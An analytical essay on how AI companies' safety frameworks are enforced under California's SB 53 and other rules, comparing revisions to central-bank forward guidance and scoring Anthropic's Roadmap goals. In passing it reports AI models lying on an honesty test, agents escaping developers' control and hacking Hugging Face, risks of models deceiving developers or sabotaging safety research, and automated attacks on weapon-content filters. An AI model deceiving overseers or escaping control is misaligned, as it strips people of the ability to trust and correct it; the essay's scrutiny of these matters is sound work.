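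The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 calculations to train. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The company must explain how it sets a threshold, but it chooses the threshold itself and decides what happens when a model crosses it.

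SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether the company follows its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalties. An engineer who took a job because of a company's framework can report a breach but can't sue over it under this law.

Legislators weakened the bill with amendments. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also let companies send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, instead of publishing the assessments.

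New York's bill changed even more. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI preferred the version that the legislature had passed, which required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company could not have escaped those duties by writing a weaker plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

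The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The Code sets out what a company's framework must contain, and the AI Office can question whether the framework is good enough. A signatory therefore has less freedom to write itself an easy plan, although the public may see only a summary of that plan.

Federal action threatens the state laws but has not yet displaced them. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the duty to follow a framework without creating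 a new one. California was still working out how to implement the law when the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a study of the choices involved, on 10 November 2026.

### The incentive to write less

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually precise rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. If SB 53 had already been in force, the Attorney General could have started with a limit that xAI had set itself. If xAI had promised only "appropriate levels of honesty", he would have had almost nothing to enforce, although the model would have been just as dishonest.

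When the law enforces a company's own plan, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague clauses, which satisfy the requirement to describe an approach without the added legal risk of precise ones.

The California fine alone is too small to explain much caution. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's rate in early 2026 by Gallagher's account, takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. But a company must also consider the publicity around a violation, the cost of an investigation, and how others could use the finding in lawsuits against it.

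The ban on misleading statements may discourage candour too. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the safest course for a company is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption weakens this argument. A large developer also has to summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, so it can't stay silent. But it can still say less in interviews and blog posts, where much of the frankest discussion has taken place.

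### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to cover the duties the law would enforce.

Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy. She says it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's firmest commitments, including its ASL-3 protections and regular Risk Reports, are in the voluntary policy.

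Anthropic's compliance framework is broader than its voluntary policy in one respect. It covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, which California includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. As GovAI noted, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of the voluntary policy. Someone who reads only that policy, the more ambitious of the two documents, would therefore miss risks that Anthropic has a legal duty to address.

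Gallagher treats the end of the pause commitment in February 2026 as a failure that current laws can't prevent. She is right that they can't, but the separation between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal framework is not the reason. Even if the policy had been the framework, Anthropic could still have dropped the commitment by publishing the new text and its reasons within 30 days, as it did.

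The split matters more for small lapses, such as the late tests and outdated text that Anthropic admitted in the policy's first year. Under SB 53, these could have been violations if the policy had been the company's legal framework. A company facing that risk would probably delete its deadlines and descriptions of particular tests, so outsiders would learn less about its work.

This is a good reason to keep aspirations and detailed procedures out of the enforceable document. Anthropic says its Roadmap gives the public "much more detail than is required under existing legislation", and few companies would publish such goals if missing one broke the law. GovAI says the Risk Reports contain broadly the information that SB 53 requires companies to give the state in regular, confidential reports. So Anthropic seems to have used some of its freedom to be more open.

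The same reasoning doesn't apply to promises that Anthropic itself calls firm. If Anthropic put its ASL-3 commitment into the compliance framework, it would lose only the freedom to break that commitment while it remained in force. Keeping firm promises in a voluntary document therefore does more to shield Anthropic from enforcement than to protect candour.

California's SB 53 still limits what Anthropic can say about its voluntary policy. The law bans misleading statements by developers about managing catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. Anthropic may break a voluntary promise without violating SB 53, but it may not knowingly give the public a materially false account of whether it kept the promise.

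### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI made a different choice from Anthropic. Its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is also the document critics cite when they accuse it of violating SB 53. The first public accusation came within six weeks of the law taking effect.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, and had therefore broken both its framework and the law.

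OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report. It believed the model lacked such autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this.

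The critics have the better argument about the text. OpenAI had to supply the condition about autonomy in another document, when it needed it. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the original wording was clear. OpenAI's staff may still have always intended the company's reading, which makes some sense because a model that can't act alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything.

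Good faith would give OpenAI only limited protection. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers a company's statements, so it could excuse an honest but mistaken claim to have complied, but it does not cover the separate duty to comply. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its own rule, OpenAI could owe a penalty even if the mistake was sincere, though the amount would depend on how serious the violation was. The legislature also told courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, which gives a company little encouragement to rely on ambiguities in its own plan.

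Nobody has settled the question. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires a company only to choose a plan, describe it honestly, and follow it until the company changes it.

Google faced a similar complaint the same month. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. Gallagher reports that a new version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project took as a sign that the mode had been running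 on a new model. If so, SB 53 may also have required Google to publish a new report, because the law applies to substantially modified models as well as new ones.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

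Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Most incidents that developers must report under the law involve death or injury, partly because legislators narrowed some categories to cases of actual harm. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

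The suit relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances. The Attorney General's Office says OpenAI repeatedly made misleading statements to users and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. The Office says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

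No court has tested these allegations yet, but the case shows that writing less would protect a company only partly. A company that had said nothing about its test environments would avoid the claim that it misled people about them. It would still face the nuisance claim, which depends on the danger it created. Keeping a plan private also offers little protection, since the state is trying to use OpenAI's internal policies against the company.

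### When a company sells shares

Securities law gives companies the opposite incentive, because investors can sue over what a company leaves out. When an American company first offers shares to the public, it is liable for materially false statements and misleading omissions in its registration statement, even if it did not mean to deceive. Congress has protected many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

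Courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred. Anthropic warned investors that it might miss a significant acceleration in AI research, and a week later added that it had already missed one. These rulings may help explain the addition.

A company can therefore protect itself by describing its dangers fully and its safeguards modestly. In its amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic warned that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too great for the insurance industry to cover. Two days later, four advocacy groups quoted the warning in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business. They also quoted Google DeepMind's April 2025 research plan on the possibility of harms that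 "permanently destroy humanity", as evidence that the companies knew the risks. Shah and colleagues wrote that plan to expose its assumptions to criticism. If courts treat such frankness mainly as an admission, AI companies will have a reason to edit it out of their researchers' work.

Investors' interests also differ from the public's. Shareholders can usually recover money only if they lost some, so a company that broke a safety promise and became more valuable would owe them little. Securities law may make Anthropic describe its risks accurately, but it doesn't require the company to reduce them.

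### Which standard the law applies

Under SB 53, a plan is a commitment until the company changes it, so compliance can depend on when the company makes the change. The invented company that replaced its virology exam and skipped the promised 30 days of outside testing would probably have complied if it had revised its framework before the release and published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. If it had released the model first and revised the framework a week later, it would have broken the law, even with the same model and evidence.

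The law therefore leaves companies plenty of room to revise their plans honestly and nearly as much to do so dishonestly, because it requires them to justify a change but sets no standard for the justification. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard eight days before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards would have been lawful, because the company published its reasons. SB 53 also doesn't clearly require a company to announce a change before acting on it, so the public could rely for up to a month on a rule that no longer applies.

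The ban on misleading statements offers some protection against false reasons for changing a safeguard, because a company's justification is a statement about how it manages risk. If managers weakened a safeguard to meet a launch date and attributed the change to new test results, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the false explanation, though not for the weaker safeguard. Employees who assess these risks could tell the Attorney General what had happened, and SB 53 protects them from retaliation. The case would be hard to prove if the managers had acted for both reasons, as they often would.

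Legislators could make such cases easier to judge by requiring thirty days' notice before a company loosens a rule, while letting it tighten one immediately. Employees and outside experts would then have time to examine the company's reasons before it released a model under the looser rule. The notice would sometimes delay a sensible correction, as it would have for the company with the virology exam. But that company had already promised thirty days of outside testing, so the notice would have delayed it no longer than keeping that promise.

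## How to tell learning from retreat, clause by clause

A safety plan can contain promises, forecasts, goals and recommendations, and a standard that suits one can be unfair to another. A company is right to change a forecast after new evidence, but new evidence is a weaker excuse for dropping a promise. Central banks have long had to deal with this difference, because people borrow and invest based on what they think a bank has told them about future interest rates.

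### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate almost to zero. It could hardly go lower, so it tried to encourage spending by telling the public how long rates would stay low, a practice called forward guidance. In January 2012 it announced that it expected very low rates until at least "late 2014".

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, pointed out that the Fed's guidance about low rates could mean two things. The Fed might have been forecasting a weak economy, in which case it would keep rates low anyway. Or it might have been promising to keep them low even after a recovery that would normally call for an increase. They called the forecast "Delphic", after the Greek oracle, and the promise "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast. Holden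 Karnofsky also used the image of being tied to the mast in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to describe the impression that Anthropic's old policy had given.

An Odyssean promise can do more than a forecast, because people who expect a boom later will spend more now. It is also harder to believe, because once the extra spending has happened, the bank would rather fight the inflation it then faces than keep its promise. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Campbell and colleagues note that central bankers, unlike Odysseus, are bound only by their reputations for accuracy and honesty. Even so, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, found that the Odyssean part of the Fed's guidance appeared to help the economy from late 2011.

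It helped less than it might have because listeners disagreed about what it meant. Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues (2018), in *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, studied surveys of professional forecasters from that period. The forecasters agreed more closely about interest rates one and two years ahead than at any time since at least 2002, yet some raised their forecasts for consumption and inflation while others lowered them. The optimists expected lower rates than the Fed's usual behaviour would have implied, so they seem to have understood it as a promise, while the pessimists seem to have understood it only as a sign that the economy would be weak.

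In the economic model that Andrade and colleagues built to explain this, the optimists spend more and the pessimists spend less, so the effects partly cancel out. If enough people interpret the promise as a forecast, a longer promise makes matters worse because they expect a longer slump. Even a bank that could keep a promise might then do better to offer only a forecast.

Two readers of Anthropic's 2023 policy could similarly have agreed about what the company would do the following year. They would have disagreed only about what it would do once keeping the policy required a significant sacrifice, and by then one of them might already have taken a job there.

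### A promise and a forecast in Australia

In February 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia promised not to raise its interest rate until inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 per cent. It forecast that this would not happen "until 2024 at the earliest". Inflation rose much sooner, and in May 2022 the Bank judged that its condition had been met and raised the rate.

By its own account, the Bank had kept its promise but got its forecast wrong. Much of the public thought it had broken a promise. Many people had taken out mortgages because they expected rates to stay the same until 2024. The broadcaster SBS reported that the Bank's governor, Philip Lowe, later told a Senate committee, "I'm sorry that people listened to what we've said".

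The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concluded that people had paid more attention to the date than to the conditions, because a date is easier to remember. The Bank had considered explaining the uncertainty more fully, but worried that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect. An AI company faces the same temptation to say less about uncertainty, since a safety plan reassures people more if they overlook the parts that may change.

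The Bank also gave notice. It softened its wording in July 2021, and in November, six months before the increase, the governor said rates might rise before 2024. That helped people still deciding whether to borrow, but it came too late for someone who had bought a house in March. Likewise, when a company announces a change to its safety plan in advance, it helps an engineer considering its job offer more than one who accepted last year.

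### Four kinds of clause

Safety plans contain more than promises and forecasts. Anthropic's current documents have at least four kinds of clause, and each calls for different questions.

| Kind of clause | Example from Anthropic | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Did Anthropic keep it? If it changed the promise, did people who relied on it hear in time to act? |
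| Forecast | AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027 | Was it roughly right, and did Anthropic update it as evidence came in? |
| Goal | Automate some investigations of cyberattacks by 1 January 2027 | Did Anthropic do the work? If not, did it report the miss and give a reason that outsiders can check? |
| Recommendation | Developers of AI that automates research should be able to argue that state-backed hackers could not steal it | Would the risk be low if everyone followed it, and is Anthropic moving towards it? |

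Although a company is expected to keep all its promises, one that meets all its goals may have chosen easy ones. A company that falls short of its own recommendation has told the public that its precautions are weaker than safety requires, even though it hasn't broken a promise.

One sentence can also contain both an assumption and a promise. In its sentence about the virology exam, the invented company assumed that a high score meant danger and promised thirty days of outside testing. It could have replaced the exam for later models and still given this one its thirty days. That way it would have learned from its laboratory trial without letting down anyone who had relied on the promise.

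Some companies will probably label every clause a forecast or a goal so that they can never break their word, but an engineer comparing two employers could then see that one of them had promised nothing. If a company leaves its clauses unlabelled, readers have to judge them by what its staff encouraged people to believe, which is how the argument over Anthropic's 2023 policy began.

### How far Anthropic separated its clauses

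Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attempted this kind of separation. It listed the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns, and moved goals with target dates into the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

Promises and goals are still hard to tell apart. In a footnote, Anthropic describes the column of its own plans as a summary of "commitments" drawn partly from other documents. One of these is the Roadmap, whose goals are not binding and which Anthropic can postpone or retire. For models past the AI research threshold, Anthropic writes in the column that it "will" complete ambitious security projects and keep comprehensive records of its AI development, but both are also Roadmap goals. Whether they are binding became a practical question in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold.

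Anthropic handled its Risk Reports better. It promises either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards a report describes or to track and report the differences. This lets it change a safeguard as it learns, as long as it reports the change.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed version 3.0 for GovAI, disliked it at first but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, which the company believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep commitments it won't follow.

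Their main reservation was that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggested Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap goals. That would be sensible, because a company can promise effort even when it can't be sure of meeting a goal.

### Questions to ask about a revision

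Even with clear labels, readers need some way of telling whether a company changed a clause because it had learned something. Five questions help:

- Did the company cite new evidence, or only an argument it could have made when it wrote the clause?
- Did it announce the change before the old clause applied? A company that already knows what a rule will cost has more reason to find fault with it.
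- Did the change come just before a launch or finding that the old clause would have made harder?
- Did the company replace the clause with something outsiders can check?
- Did anyone outside the company review the change?

The table applies the first four to changes that Anthropic made between 2025 and 2026.

| Change | New evidence? | Announced before the clause applied? | Close to a launch or finding? | Checkable replacement? |
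|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025: security standard covers fewer insiders | No, an argument | Yes | Yes, eight days before | No |
| February 2026: end of the pause commitment | Yes about unclear tests, no about rivals | Yes | No | Partly, in Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| February 2026: end of the threshold for automating junior research work | Yes, tests no longer settled the question | Yes, though perhaps only just | Yes | Yes, in Risk Reports |
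| July 2026: AI that only prevents a slowdown no longer counts towards the AI research threshold | No, an argument | Probably | Yes | Yes, a clearer formula |

Of the four changes, the May 2025 footnote does worst. Ending the pause commitment was the biggest loosening, but it does fairly well because Anthropic explained it at length before any model had made a decision necessary. That counts in favor of how Anthropic made the change, but it does not settle what the company owed people who had relied on the commitment.

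The threshold for junior research work shows why it helps to judge a rewritten plan clause by clause. GovAI notes that if a model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped the threshold two weeks after admitting that it was getting hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, so the timing looks bad. But when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. By the time it dropped the requirement, Anthropic had already started doing much of the work involved.

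The July change took effect a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed the AI research threshold. The timing is awkward, but the new formula gave METR something definite to check.

Timing alone is weak evidence of retreat, because AI companies are nearly always close to a launch. If a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its policy on random dates, about 13 per cent of its revisions will fall within the eight days before a release. Stronger evidence would be that the company could not have released the model under the old policy. OpenAI rewrote its framework the day before it released o3, but o3 would have passed under the old version too.

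None of the four changes needed approval from outside Anthropic. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review does not cover "substantive outcomes".

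Anthropic could fix this by asking the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports whether the evidence supports each loosening of the policy. It already requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff, and it asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

### Which way the changes go

A long series of revisions can help distinguish learning from retreat, even when a single revision is impossible to classify. If a company set each rule at the level it thought right, new evidence should sometimes show that the rule was too strict and sometimes that it was too lax. If the company could predict that nearly all its rules would turn out too strict, it should have written looser ones at the start.

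Suppose a company has made 12 changes and 10 of them loosened its rules. If each change was equally likely to loosen or tighten the rules, 79 of the 2^12 = 4,096 possible sequences would have at least 10 loosenings (66 with exactly 10, 12 with 11 and one with 12), a chance of about 2 per cent. A reader would have good reason to suspect that something besides evidence was driving the changes.

But the two directions may not have been equally likely. A company might write an ambitious first draft to push its staff, or because it would rather start too strict than too lax. If it then learned honestly, it would mostly loosen the rules. If each change had a 75 per cent chance of being a loosening for this reason alone, 10 or more loosenings out of 12 would happen about 39 per cent of the time and would hardly be suspicious. However, models keep getting more capable, and new evidence of danger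 should lead companies to tighten the rules.

Companies also change several rules at once. If the 12 changes came from four rewrites, each of which moved three rules the same way, then all 12 would be loosenings if just four rewrites in a row loosened the rules. The chance of that is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. A simple count also gives the end of a pause commitment the same weight as a change to a footnote.

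A company could make the test much stronger by stating in the first draft which way it expects each rule to move. If it wrote, "We have set this safety margin high and expect to lower it once we can measure the risk", a later reduction would be unsurprising. If it instead loosened a rule it had expected to tighten, it would need a better explanation.

Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules, and a count of each would depend on how one divided up the rewrites. It has mostly loosened its rules about what it must do before it trains or releases a dangerous model, and mostly tightened its rules about what it must publish and who may review it. There are exceptions on both sides, such as the thresholds it added in 2024 and 2025. This pattern fits Anthropic's stated view that one company can be open about risks it can't remove alone. It also fits its critics' view that disclosure burdens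 a company less than restraint does.

### Scoring the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap is a good place to try both standards because Anthropic logs the date and reason for each change and archives the original wording of old goals. By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had reported results for seven goals.

| Goal | Target date in 2026, unless stated | Result | As a commitment | As a learning exercise |
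|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Two under way by 2 April | Kept, within about a day | Too early to judge |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March | Kept | Unclear, since the report is private |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July | Logged as complete on 8 July | Kept, perhaps a week late | Little to judge |
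| Study extreme security practices | 15 May, then 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | First date dropped, second met | Good |
| Build a prototype for verifying a model's outputs | 30 September | "Broadly achieved" in full | Kept | Good |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its constitution | 1 October | Retired on 19 October | Partly missed | Mixed |
| Outdo outside attackers on its own filters | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October | Kept early, on a slightly narrower test | Very good |

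Anthropic's attack on its own filters is the clearest success. The company had paid outsiders to try to get its models to answer eight questions about biological weapons. It then ran its automated system on the same questions against three generations of filters, which gave 24 comparisons. The system won 23 and tied one, and it needed one or two days where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. The original goal also covered chemical weapons and referred to the outsiders' collective ability, while each comparison used only their best entry, but these differences are small next to such a lopsided result. An attacker with a similar system might do equally well. Six weeks after logging the result, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers. The automated attacks may have contributed to that decision, but this is a guess.

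Anthropic postponed the study of extreme security practices on 5 May, ten days before it was due. Judged as a commitment, this was a deadline withdrawn at short notice, with a reason given. It looks better as a learning exercise. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world, would be feasible within a year or two. It then built prototype environments and measured how much they slowed work. By October it had at least partly changed its mind and was planning to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It skipped the physical security controls that the project was supposed to include, but on the same day it added the physical security of its data centres to a different goal.

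The log also records that on 29 July Anthropic changed the study's deadline from 15 to 30 September and called the earlier date a typing error. Without that entry, the change could have looked like a second, quieter postponement. Anthropic's page from May supports the explanation, because the log entry above the goal already gave 30 September, although the goal's heading gave 15 September.

The other security project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker had tampered with the model. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic and caught one harmless fault. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page now links to a public account of the project's progress, so other researchers can examine some of the work.

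Anthropic finished its data retention report three days early, so it had not abandoned the goal when it removed it from the page in May. It had also committed to publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it would not, and it made that announcement with several days to spare. Anthropic therefore kept the clause as written, although its opening summary had spoken more simply of setting "new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the report. As in Australia, a reader who remembered only the simpler version would have expected more. Anthropic said that the report had helped lead to a major project on data retention for some future models, and that other internal processes would keep that project moving. Outsiders can't see the report or the processes, so it is hard to judge what Anthropic learned.

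The goal on Claude's constitution had several parts, which should be judged separately. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and assessed its models against it. It dropped the regular check on training data because the check had found nothing new. That is a fair reason, although the check may also have been weak. Anthropic could find out by planting unsuitable examples in the data and seeing whether the check catches them. It plainly missed another part of the goal, admitting that it had challenged its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than it intended, and it gave no reason.

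In July Anthropic had also "clarified" when it must update the public constitution. The 90-day limit used to run from internal updates to the text. It now runs from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which would normally come later. This small loosening shows why readers should compare the old and new wording instead of relying on the company's label for a change.

Anthropic attached a level of confidence to many of these goals, so readers can also judge them as forecasts. It was highly confident that it would finish the data report and start the security projects, and it did both. It was moderately confident about the automated attacks, which it completed early. It was more confident about the parts of the constitution goal that did not depend on interpretability (methods for examining what happens inside a model), but the interpretability work went well and the shortfall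 came elsewhere. Seven goals are too few to show whether Anthropic's confidence is reliable, but the record would be more useful as it grows if Anthropic gave percentages instead of "high" and "moderate".

One of Anthropic's open goals will be almost impossible to fail. The goal is to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why Anthropic decided not to propose one. It will probably have something to publish, since Amodei set out principles for AI legislation in his November essay. But meeting the goal would show only that Anthropic had published a document, and readers would have to judge the proposal itself.

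All these scores are based on Anthropic's own account. The next check will come in its Risk Report due by February 2027, if the company keeps to its schedule. Version 3.0 requires each report to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals that Anthropic failed to meet. Anthropic has so far described the constitution goal as "retired", and the report should show whether the company also counts any part of that goal as a failure.
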